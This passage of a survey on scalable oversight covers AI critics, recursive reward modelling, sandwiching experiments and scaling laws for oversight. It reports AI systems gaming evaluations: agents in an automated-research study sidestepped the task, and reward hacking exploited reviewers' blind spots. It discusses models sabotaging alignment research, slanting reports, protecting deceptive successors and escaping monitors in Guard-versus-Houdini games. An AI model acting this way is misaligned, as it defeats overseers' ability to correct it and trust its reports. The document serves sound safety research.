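| English, smaller model | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People did much better with the AI's answers than alone, and also better than the AI. Adding critiques helped in three of the four cases. Adding critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four, by 1.6 to 4.7 points, and raised it by 7.8 points in the other. Wen, Lou and colleagues present the results as encouraging for recursion. The results are some evidence that adding critiques helps, but with so few questions and such irregular changes, they provide little evidence about adding critiques of critiques.

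The results were weakest when AI models did all the judging. On difficult questions, one model with 14 billion parameters chose the right answer 98% of the time when both of the answers it had to criticise were right, 56% when only one was, and 1% when neither was. Much stronger models exist now, so these figures do not describe current critics, but they show that a critic can add almost nothing to the material it receives.

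The experiment also included no training, so it does not show what would happen to critiques of critiques if the models were rewarded for persuading participants.

### Critics in 2026

More recent studies have put critics to work inside the training process. A reward model may prefer the better of two answers for a bad reason, and one way to find out is to have it explain its choice. *EnGRICH* (2026) compared reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers. For each pair, GPT-5.5 turned human feedback into a checklist of separate points and matched the reward model's claims to them. The score is

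F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points on the human checklist. A critique with five claims that fully matches three of four human points scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it adds a sixth claim that is not on the checklist, the score falls to 6/10, even if the claim describes a real flaw that the person missed. This makes the measure useful for checking whether a critic's reasons resemble human ones, but it cannot credit a critic for seeing further than people do.

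*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) is closer to recursive reward modelling, since a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers and the stronger model learns from the critiques. Weak critics are often wrong, so the researchers had the stronger model revise its answer in response to each critique. They kept the critique only if the revised answer was correct and a separate check judged the critique relevant and useful. The second check is needed because a strong model might ignore a worthless critique and fix the mistake on its own. However, the first check requires knowing the correct answer, and scalable oversight is meant for tasks where nobody knows it. The method may still produce critics that transfer to such tasks, but this would have to be tested separately.

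Other researchers have deployed critics on work that takes experts hours to evaluate. In 2018, Leike and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that reviews research papers, and AAAI-26, a large AI conference, has now used such a system. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes the system, which could search the web and run code, and which wrote all its reviews in less than 24 hours. The researchers planted errors in published papers and found that the system caught significantly more of them than its underlying model did alone. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and organisers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

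The test with planted errors is stronger evidence than the survey, because the researchers knew which errors the system should find. Experts who answered the survey found the reviews helpful, but they chose whether to take part, and an expert can find a review convincing without checking it. Neither the test nor the survey shows whether the conference accepted better papers as a result of the reviews.

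### What laboratories report using

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's statements suggest that the claim is too strong about the review of finished work but may be right about training.

In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its collection of human judgements for RLHF. The announcement described a plan and reported no results from such use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues later wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT had shaped OpenAI's methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They describe a newer critic that can read a whole codebase, can run programs, and reviews every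 proposed code change inside OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

Programmers acted on 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments on code changes. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for changes written by people. People therefore often found the comments worth acting on, but these figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

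Trębacz and colleagues designed the reviewer to make fewer comments than it could, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. A comment is worth making if the following is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a code change has a 5% chance of containing a bug that would waste ten hours. A person needs half an hour to check a warning about it, and a false alarm reduces trust, which does as much harm as losing another hour. The expected value of the warning is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.95 hours, so the reviewer should leave it out. In training, an automated system can process the same warning with almost no effort, so it may be worth acting on. OpenAI therefore uses separate automated checks to train its coding models and tolerates more false alarms from them.

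In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) presented the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. This is reasonable, since the reviewer is an AI system that helps people evaluate code they might not have time to read closely, and it can be right when they are wrong. Trębacz recalled dismissing a comment on her own code and discovering only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. She also warned that developers were starting to rely on a clean review, and that because the same model writes and reviews code, it might learn to write flawed code that its own reviews miss.

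The deployed reviewer is therefore a documented production use of AI critique, unless "scalable oversight protocols" means only methods for producing a training signal. Bodkin and colleagues do not limit the term that way, and the definition they quote covers supervision in general. They themselves report that Anthropic's guardrails for AI-written code include automatic reviews, and that people step in only by exception. That may be a weaker example, because automatic review can replace a person's judgement instead of improving it.

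There is less public evidence that AI-assisted human judgements are used in training. OpenAI's automated checks affect what its coding models learn, but OpenAI does not describe a person using a critique to reach a better judgement. Trębacz suggested that developers' reactions to the deployed reviewer could provide training signals for recursive reward modelling, but did not report that they had been used this way. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher presented critiques for human raters as a research project. None of these statements describes a frontier model trained on judgements that people made with an AI critic's help, though laboratories keep many details of their training private, so some may already do this.

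## Whether mistakes grow from one level to the next

A critic that misses a bug in one program does limited harm, but in recursive reward modelling the same miss can affect the training of the next assistant, which then helps to train the agent after it. Leike and colleagues left open whether the mistakes of one agent, A(k−1), lead to larger mistakes in the training of the next, A(k), or whether developers can set up the process so that small mistakes die out.

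### The induction argument

The argument for trusting a long chain of agents resembles proof by induction. To prove a statement for every whole number, a mathematician shows that it holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. For agents, the argument goes like this:

1. The user can judge A1's work unaided, so training makes A1 aligned, meaning that it does what the user intends.
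2. If A(k−1) is aligned, it gives the user honest and useful help in judging A(k), so training makes A(k) aligned as well.

Every agent in the chain would then be aligned, including those whose work the user could never judge alone. Leike and colleagues say this holds only if the accumulation of errors has a limit and reward modelling produces aligned agents in the first place.

The premise about A1 is fairly secure, since developers can choose a first task that people judge well. But people share some mistakes even on simple tasks, and the reward model learns them, so A1 will be only approximately aligned. Induction doesn't work for approximate statements, because small errors can add up over many steps. If each level has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, a chain of five levels preserves it about 95% of the time, and a chain of 69 levels only about half the time.

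The premise about later agents can fail in more ways. An aligned assistant may do its best and still overlook a flaw. Even if every judgement is right, the agent may learn a different objective that earns the same reward during training. Leike and colleagues discuss a related problem, the "reward-result gap" between what the reward model rewards and what the trained agent seems to pursue.

The argument also requires that people can assess the work of an aligned A(k). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research on whether the next generation is safe to deploy. That research has to show that the next agent isn't scheming and that people will be able to assess the next agent's own research. If they can't, they won't be able to use that research to judge the generation after that, even if the agent that produced it is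 well-meaning.

### How errors could add up

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let e(k) be the share of judgements at level k that are wrong, and suppose that

e(k) = a + b × e(k−1)

Here a is the share the user would get wrong even with a perfect assistant, and b measures how strongly the assistant's errors carry over to the next level. The user judges A1 unaided, so e(1) = a. With a = 0.02, the error rates are:

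| Level | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 14.9% |

When b is below 1, the error rate settles at a/(1 − b), which is 4% for b = 0.5. When b is above 1, the error rate keeps growing, and for b = 1.2 it passes 50% at level ten. A short chain limits this growth, so Leike's guess that three to five levels would often be enough is relevant here too.

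The model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured a or b for a real chain, and both would probably change from level to level. A single error rate also treats a missed spelling mistake and a missed security hole as equally bad.

There are reasons to hope that b is below 1. The user will notice some of the assistant's mistakes, and training can correct others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. If feedback is nearly right, the simplest pattern that fits most of it may be the behaviour the developers wanted, and the model may never learn the errors. This is less likely when the errors also follow a simple pattern, such as approving whatever sounds confident.

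In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger language models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The small supervisors were right 79.2% of the time on average. The larger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5%, so they ended up making fewer mistakes than their supervisors. When trained on correct answers instead, the larger models could answer some questions that their supervisors got wrong. On those questions, the larger models trained on the supervisors' answers were still right 71.9% of the time.

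This is decent evidence that a model need not inherit all its supervisor's errors. But the larger models only learned to reproduce answers. In recursive reward modelling, the agent searches for whatever earns the highest reward, which gives it more opportunity to find and exploit errors.

Research on models that learn from AI-generated data offers a looser comparison. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reviews findings that quality can collapse over several generations when generated data replace the original data. Errors can stay bounded, however, if each generation trains on all the real and generated data so far. By analogy, including the user's own judgements at every level might limit errors in a chain of agents. The analogy is weaker at higher levels, where those judgements depend on what the assistants report.

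### Blind spots that models share

An assistant is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues start from a simpler measure that compares how often both are right or both are wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. If one model then checks the other by answering the same questions itself, it will miss 55% of the other's errors. It would miss only 10% if the errors were independent, even though each model's accuracy is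 the same in both cases.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also takes into account how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer. They used it to study nine language models that judged, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

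The researchers then compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, assistants will get worse at catching errors that people can't catch. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, and it doesn't show that similarity causes the judges' bias. It is still a good reason to doubt that using a different company's model makes a check independent.

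Similarity also affects how much a model gains from its supervisor. In the training experiments, the larger models improved more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. Recursive reward modelling would often lack this advantage, because developers may use copies of one model as both agent and assistant.

### Training that finds the evaluator's errors

Reinforcement learning can make b larger than the assistant's error rate suggests. If an assistant overlooks a kind of flaw, reward hacking can make that flaw far more common, as with the research papers whose data nobody checked. The agent then produces more of the work that the assistant judges badly, even though the assistant has not become worse.

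*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this would leave AI-written research with the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. It adds that agents may make mistakes people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that researchers are checking it for scheming.

A single mistake can also spread widely. If an agent designs a flawed measure of honesty, and later agents try to score well on it, the flaw affects all of their work. In the simple model, b would then be well above 1.

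The human evaluator may get worse as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop, which developers need not intend. A tired supervisor starts to approve plans quickly if the explanations read smoothly. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The supervisor then has even less reason to look closely. The loop is plausible but unmeasured, and it suggests that *a* could rise during training too.

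### Assistants with aims of their own

The mistakes discussed so far have been unintentional. An assistant that pursues its own aims is more dangerous, because it can influence which mistakes the user makes. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes outer alignment, where the training objective is a good one, from inner alignment, where the trained model pursues that objective.

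To examine outer alignment, Hubinger asks what recursive reward modelling would produce if training worked perfectly. The result would be an endless tree of models and people. The model at the top maximises a reward learned from the judgements of a person, who consults another model trained in the same way on another person's judgements, and so on. If the models learned by imitation instead, as in one form of iterated amplification, the ideal tree would contain only people consulting each other, and developers could hope to make it safe by controlling what those people do.

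The tree for recursive reward modelling also contains models trained to maximise reward, whose behaviour is much harder to predict. Hubinger calls the tree's alignment "a very open question". These models could consider ideas that no person would have and carry out long-term strategies. This might make the system more capable than a tree of people, but also makes it more dangerous. Hubinger warns that the models might "jockey for control of the tree" if they care about the final output in different ways.

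Suppose an assistant reporting on a proposed chip design prefers that the company build a different chip. It might slant its report to get that chip built, even if the slanted report earned a lower reward. An assistant that cared only about the reward for its current task would have no reason to do this. Hubinger suggests checking that models care only about the current task in this way, which he calls "myopia", but expects the check to be harder when a task involves many steps.

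To address inner alignment, Hubinger adds a safeguard to the original proposal. A person inspects each new model for deception with an assistant's help, and training penalises whatever looks dangerous. Reward modelling might produce better assistants for this inspection than imitation would, but it might also produce more deceptive models. The safeguard relies on the assistant's honesty, so a deceptive assistant could protect a deceptive successor. No fixed value of b describes this case, because the error rate might look low for several levels and then jump.

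Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can produce such aims. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) cited controlled experiments in which models trained on production coding environments learned to sabotage alignment research. The experiments do not show how often this happens.

### Ways to keep errors from growing

Leike and colleagues suggest using an ensemble of agents, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose three assistants each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of flaws get past all three. But if half of each assistant's misses are flaws that none of them can see, about 10% get past all three, and adding more assistants of the same kind would hardly reduce that.

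An ensemble therefore needs assistants that fail in different ways. In a 2025 post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Joshua Clymer imagines slightly different AI simulations of Eliezer Yudkowsky. They would look for faults in each other, partly by using lie detectors on each other's internals, and then repair those faults. Clymer did not know whether this would work. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the simulations would have to differ substantially.

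Leike and colleagues also propose training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. This would reward an assistant for reporting its predecessor's errors, provided that the user can confirm them. Developers could test how well this works by planting mistakes in an assistant's reports, much as OpenAI planted errors to train CriticGPT, and counting how many change the user's verdict. This would give a rough estimate of b, but only for the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant.

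Collecting feedback throughout training also helps, because it lets the user correct exploits. Leike and colleagues would like the agent to help decide when it needs feedback, for example by indicating when it is uncertain. In a chain, the user also has to correct the agent at the right level. If A2 exploits a flaw in A1's reports, collecting more judgements based on those reports makes the problem worse, so the user has to find the flaw in A1 and retrain it.

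Developers can also make each agent only slightly more capable than the assistant that helps evaluate it. Smaller steps probably make each agent's work easier to judge, but reaching a given level of ability takes more of them, and each step adds a chance of failure.

### Measuring oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on this trade-off. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, which tries to escape the Guard's control. They had many language models play both roles and gave each model a separate rating for each role. As in chess, the ratings predict who will win:

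P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 9% of the time when the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once it played perfectly. A simple counting game followed this pattern. The four oversight games differed in which side gained more from greater ability:

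| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from greater general ability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

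The gap in the last column is the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the strongest Houdini, and the estimates assume the best number of steps between them. These estimates fall further for larger gaps. A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, so debate's much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

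In a chain, a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger model. If the Guard wins, that model becomes the trusted Guard for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and greater ability raises both kinds of rating equally. The formula gives these chances that the whole chain succeeds:

| Guard's chance against an equally capable Houdini | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
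|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 9% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

Splitting the gap into smaller steps helps only if the Guard has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. Even then, too many steps reduce the chance of success. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when equally capable opponents are evenly matched and both gain equally from greater ability. In the three games where the Guard gained more from greater ability than its opponent, the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for medium-sized gaps and one step for larger ones.

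Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and this makes that assumption more precise. The assistant needs enough of an advantage to judge an agent more capable than itself, and it has to keep that advantage as both improve. Engels and colleagues recommend taking this into account when designing oversight tasks.

Their percentages are not forecasts of how often real oversight would fail. They calculated them from single games, assuming that the steps in a chain were independent, and did not run any chains. They also told the Houdinis to resist oversight, which makes the estimates too pessimistic for agents that only make honest mistakes. But the calculation is optimistic in treating a model as fully trustworthy after one win by the Guard, since a model can behave well in one test and still be misaligned.

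### Whether each generation can align the next

In November 2025, researchers argued over whether developers could rely on such a chain in practice. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proposes using an aligned model X to help supervise and align its successor, X+1. Garriga-Alonso thinks that models learn what is good and bad from their original training data, and that further training then quickly draws them towards good behaviour. He compares the plan to induction, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the aligned starting model. He adds that X+1 is less capable than X for most of its training, so X can help instil good values early.

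Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the opposite possibility in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*. Under their "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", an AI system that starts aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment at every step using fixed and unreliable measures. Suppose each modification has a 3% chance of introducing a fault that the measures can't detect, and nothing removes these faults. After 30 modifications, the chance of at least one such fault is about 60%. Clymer does not think the hypothesis always holds. If Garriga-Alonso is right that training draws models back towards good behaviour, training would remove many of these faults before they accumulated.

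Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, agreed that having each model help align the next was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. But his post from the same month, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that developers had not yet faced the hard part, because they could still understand what models were doing by reading records of their work. Once they no longer can, they will need what Hubinger calls "one-shotting alignment", a training process they trust even though they can't reliably check the result. He expects the best evidence for such a process to come from testing it beforehand on models researchers have deliberately misaligned.

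Hubinger also argued that AI capabilities were growing exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next would keep widening. Another researcher replied that this depended on how capabilities were measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete was growing exponentially, but their chess-style ratings were rising roughly in a straight line. If the ratings are the right measure, a new model's chance of beating its predecessor stays about the same from one generation to the next. Engels and colleagues' results suggest that neither measure settles the question, because a constant gap in general ability can still produce a growing gap in oversight, as in Backdoor Code.

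Hubinger was most worried about sabotage. A misaligned model that did the research on aligning its successor could align the successor to itself, even if it were not capable of taking over the world, and misalignment would pass down the chain. Garriga-Alonso replied that developers would have plenty of time to examine such a model with the help of its predecessor, and expected signs of sabotage to appear in its written reasoning. Hubinger was less confident, because a model could ruin an experiment just by reversing the sign of a result, which takes little reasoning.

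Garriga-Alonso cited the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues as evidence that an aligned model can help people supervise a stronger one. People in that experiment worked with a single model and nobody trained a successor, so it could not show whether errors grow over several levels.

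## What a sandwiching experiment is and when one can be run

People need oversight methods for AI work they can't judge themselves, but this also makes it hard to tell whether the methods succeed. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggested testing these methods on tasks that some people can judge and others can't. She called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the abilities of the two groups.

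Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, had learned from so much writing about illness that it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had only learned to continue text plausibly, so it might imitate a badly informed forum post as readily as a doctor. Cotra wanted to know whether people without medical training could get the model's best advice out of it, and how they could tell that they had. She also hoped to see non-programmers supervise a model that writes code, and poor writers give feedback to a model that writes mystery stories.

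Superhuman ability alone doesn't make a task suitable for sandwiching. A Go program can play far better than its supervisors, but Go is unsuitable because, like chess, it has a built-in score.

### Roles and loops

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with three roles:

- The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. They oversee the model.
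- The model has most or all of the necessary knowledge, but doesn't reliably use it as the non-experts want.
- The experts could supervise the task properly themselves. They score the result at the end and contribute nothing before that.

The ban on expert help includes anything experts have already written, so non-experts who want medical advice from a model can't look it up in the medical literature. One reader of Cotra's proposal worried that the problem would be too easy, because developers could train the model on a collection of expert medical advice. This might produce a good medical chatbot, but it wouldn't show how to oversee tasks too hard for any expert, because no such collection exists for those tasks. The model's original training data will already include plenty of expert writing and plenty of nonsense, and the non-experts will have difficulty telling which of the two an answer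 comes from.

The experiment consists of one loop inside another:

```
repeat (outer loop):
    researchers choose or revise an oversight method
    repeat (inner loop):
        non-experts use the method to direct or train the model
    until the non-experts are satisfied
    experts score the result
until the researchers reach a verdict on the method
```

The non-experts must decide themselves when the inner loop ends. In real use no expert would check the result afterwards, so a method has to produce a good result and give people good reason to trust it. A group that is right 80% of the time and knows which of its answers are doubtful may be safer than one that is right 85% of the time and certain of every answer. The eventual aim is a method that works on the first pass through the inner loop, without correction from the outer loop.

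Bowman and colleagues started with two simplifications. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. An answer key is cheap and consistent, but it exists only for questions with settled answers. It also can't show how well the model would have done under an expert's supervision, which was the comparison in the original design.

### Lack of ability and misalignment

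A model may answer badly because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it to what the user wants. Sandwiching is meant to study the second problem. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as training on a modest number of good examples, makes it perform well. The idea is that so few examples could not have taught the model the subject. They call the model misaligned, whether or not it has a hidden aim, if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when someone just asks it to do the task.

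For example, a model might get 60% of questions about drug interactions right when asked directly, and 85% after training on a few hundred expert answers. Most of the knowledge behind that gain was probably already in the model, so non-experts might be able to draw it out. If the same training raised its score only to 62%, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and better questioning is unlikely to help much. Researchers can use expert answers to check that a task is suitable, as long as the non-experts don't see them.

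The test isn't exact, because nobody has defined how small an intervention has to be. Bowman and colleagues also treat it as initial evidence of misalignment if people working with the model do much better than the model alone. This seems to me weaker evidence than the training test would provide, because the people may have supplied something the model lacked, such as correct arithmetic.

### The share of the gap closed

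Researchers can express the result as the share of the gap closed, which compares the assisted non-experts with a baseline and with the experts:

gap closed = (assisted score − baseline score) / (expert score − baseline score)

A value of 0 means that the method made no difference, and 1 means that the non-experts did as well as the experts. The value depends heavily on the baseline. Take an experiment with these scores:

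| Who answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 50% |
| Model alone | 65% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75% |
| Experts | 90% |

The method closes 62.5% of the gap (25/40) when measured from the non-experts' unaided score, and 40% (10/25) when measured from the model's score. The second figure is the one that matters for oversight, because non-experts who copied every answer from the model would score 65% and close 37.5% of the gap from their unaided score without overseeing anything. If they scored 60% with the model's help, they would have made its answers worse but would still close 25% of that gap. Measured from the model's score, the result would be −20%.

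The model must also be tested alone with good prompting and sampling, because a team that beats a badly prompted model may only have prompted it better. In the first sandwiching experiment, the model's accuracy on a reading task rose from 59% to 67% when it reasoned before answering and a reward model picked the best of 20 attempts.

The measure is unreliable in small experiments. With 100 questions, a measured score of 75% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. In the example above, the share of the gap closed could then be anywhere from 6% to 74%, even if the other scores were exact. The problem gets worse as the model's score approaches the experts' score. If the model scores 88% and the experts score 90%, one question out of 100 changes the result by half the gap.

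### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Like sandwiching, weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weak supervisor, a stronger model and a trusted score. A weak model answers a set of questions, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those answers. The stronger model may still outperform its teacher, as in the training experiments by Goel and colleagues. Sandwiching researchers try to help the supervisor judge better, while weak-to-strong researchers leave the supervisor as unreliable as before and look for training methods that keep the stronger model from copying its mistakes.

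Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents find such methods. It measures success by the "performance gap recovered", which resembles the share of the gap closed. The baseline is the weak teacher's score, and the upper limit is the strong student's score when trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student it trains scores 70%, and the upper limit is 80%, the method recovers half the gap.

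Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and recovered 0.97. Their 800 combined hours of research cost about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which they had not used to develop it. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

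The agents could send each idea to a server that scored it against the correct answers. This is like asking the experts in a sandwiching experiment for a verdict after every small change, and such frequent feedback encourages methods that suit only one pair of models and one dataset. Some agents also avoided doing the task as intended. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code was correct, but ran the code against tests to get the answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. A human team could break the rule against expert input in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

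### Making people into non-experts

The easiest way to find non-experts is to choose a subject that most people don't know, such as one tested in professional exams. Another way is to give people who could do the task too little time. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

Researchers can also withhold text from participants. The model might read a whole scientific paper while the participants see only the abstract. People who read the full paper then provide the correct answers, so the researchers don't need to hire specialists.

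These restrictions are convenient, but they imitate only some of the ways people can be less capable than an AI system. Someone with five minutes to search a story still understands every sentence in it and can check a quotation in seconds, but a person supervising research in an unfamiliar field may not understand the evidence even with unlimited time. Success under a time limit is therefore better evidence about oversight of long documents than about oversight of work that people can't understand.

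Researchers also have to confirm that the participants are non-experts. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each of two tasks, and in each group one person did much better than the rest without any help. On the examination questions, this person scored 84% and the others averaged 57%. On the stories, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both outliers also beat the model, so the researchers left them out. This kept the participants less capable than the model, as sandwiching requires, but it made the experiment less likely to show cases where the model's help is useless. Screening participants with a separate test beforehand would avoid having to decide afterwards whose results to keep.

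The task also has to leave room for improvement. If ordinary feedback from non-experts already brings the model close to expert level, the experiment can't show whether a more elaborate method would help.

### A weaker model in place of the person

Human participants are slow and expensive, so some researchers have suggested "artificial sandwiching", in which a weaker AI model plays the non-expert. An experiment might then take an hour instead of a week, and researchers could try many more methods.

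One proposal uses chess, with a strong program as the expert and a weaker one, trained on fewer games, as the non-expert. The assistant is a copy of the strong program with a deliberate fault. It might recommend a random move some of the time, or have learned to lose in ways that only a strong player would notice. The weaker program can ask the assistant for advice during games and then learn from those games. Because the assistant is a copy of the expert, researchers know it can play well, and they can control exactly how misaligned it is. Random moves are a mild test, since they would usually look bad even to a mediocre player. An assistant that loses subtly is closer to the case that worries safety researchers.

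A critic of artificial sandwiching objected that it leaves out the most interesting part, which is getting an AI system to learn what a particular person wants. In chess, both programs already have the same goal. The critic suggested giving the small model a goal that the large one has to discover through their interaction. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes close to this, because each simulated website customer has its own target document.

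A model may also be a poor substitute for a person, because it doesn't get tired, may be easier or harder to persuade, and may share the assistant's blind spots. Artificial sandwiching is most useful for ruling out methods that don't work, before researchers test the rest on people.

### Answer keys that identify the error

An ordinary answer key shows whether the non-expert reached the right verdict, but not whether they had a good reason. A judge who finds the real error in 40% of flawed solutions and guesses on the rest will still reject 70% overall. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that verdicts alone give little assurance that a method will work on harder problems. Judges may be relying on rules of thumb, such as distrusting long explanations, that fail when the problems change.

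Their collection has more than 2,400 samples that annotators considered reliable, with questions on medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. For most flawed solutions, experts recorded where the error was or what was wrong. In one set, arguments about computer programs reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so a judge has to find the fault in the reasoning.

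Marked errors can also show why a method gets worse on harder questions. In a debate, the judge may be getting confused more often, or the debaters may be winning by objecting to flaws that don't exist. An ordinary answer key would show the same fall in accuracy in both cases. The second case would be more worrying, because training would then reward dishonest arguments.

Recchia and colleagues tested eight language models and found differences between them large enough for the weaker ones to judge the stronger ones. They used another model to decide whether a description of an error matched the expert's, so part of the experts' role was automated. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. A question is useful for sandwiching only as long as experts answer it better than the model, so collections like theirs need harder questions as models improve.

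### When doctors can no longer act as the experts

Doctors were the obvious experts for Cotra's example in 2021, but by late 2026 they no longer clearly qualified. On 22 October, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians on simulated cases. The system started with limited information, asked questions, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it was right in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

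The physicians were generalists working alone, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, and a team of specialists might have done much better. The simulation also didn't measure whether patients would fare better. Still, the result means that researchers can't assume an ordinary doctor can check such a system's diagnoses. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still recognise it once the system explains the evidence, but the study didn't test this. If doctors can't do so, a sandwiching experiment would lack the experts it needs to check the answers.

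The gap-closed formula fails in this situation too. With the model's 83% as the baseline and the physicians' 36% as the expert score, a team that made the model's diagnoses much worse, scoring 60%, would still appear to close 49% of the gap, because both differences in the formula are negative.

Each case in the study came with a known diagnosis, so the answers could be marked. Researchers could still use such cases in a sandwiching experiment, with the answer key in place of the experts and the generalist physicians as the non-experts. This would be useful because doctors would have to oversee a medical AI system, but it would work only for cases that other doctors have already solved.

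Microsoft plans to compare the system's assessments of hospital patients with physicians' independent evaluations. EconoTimes gives no start date. Where the two disagree, researchers would need later test results or a panel of specialists to decide which is right.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

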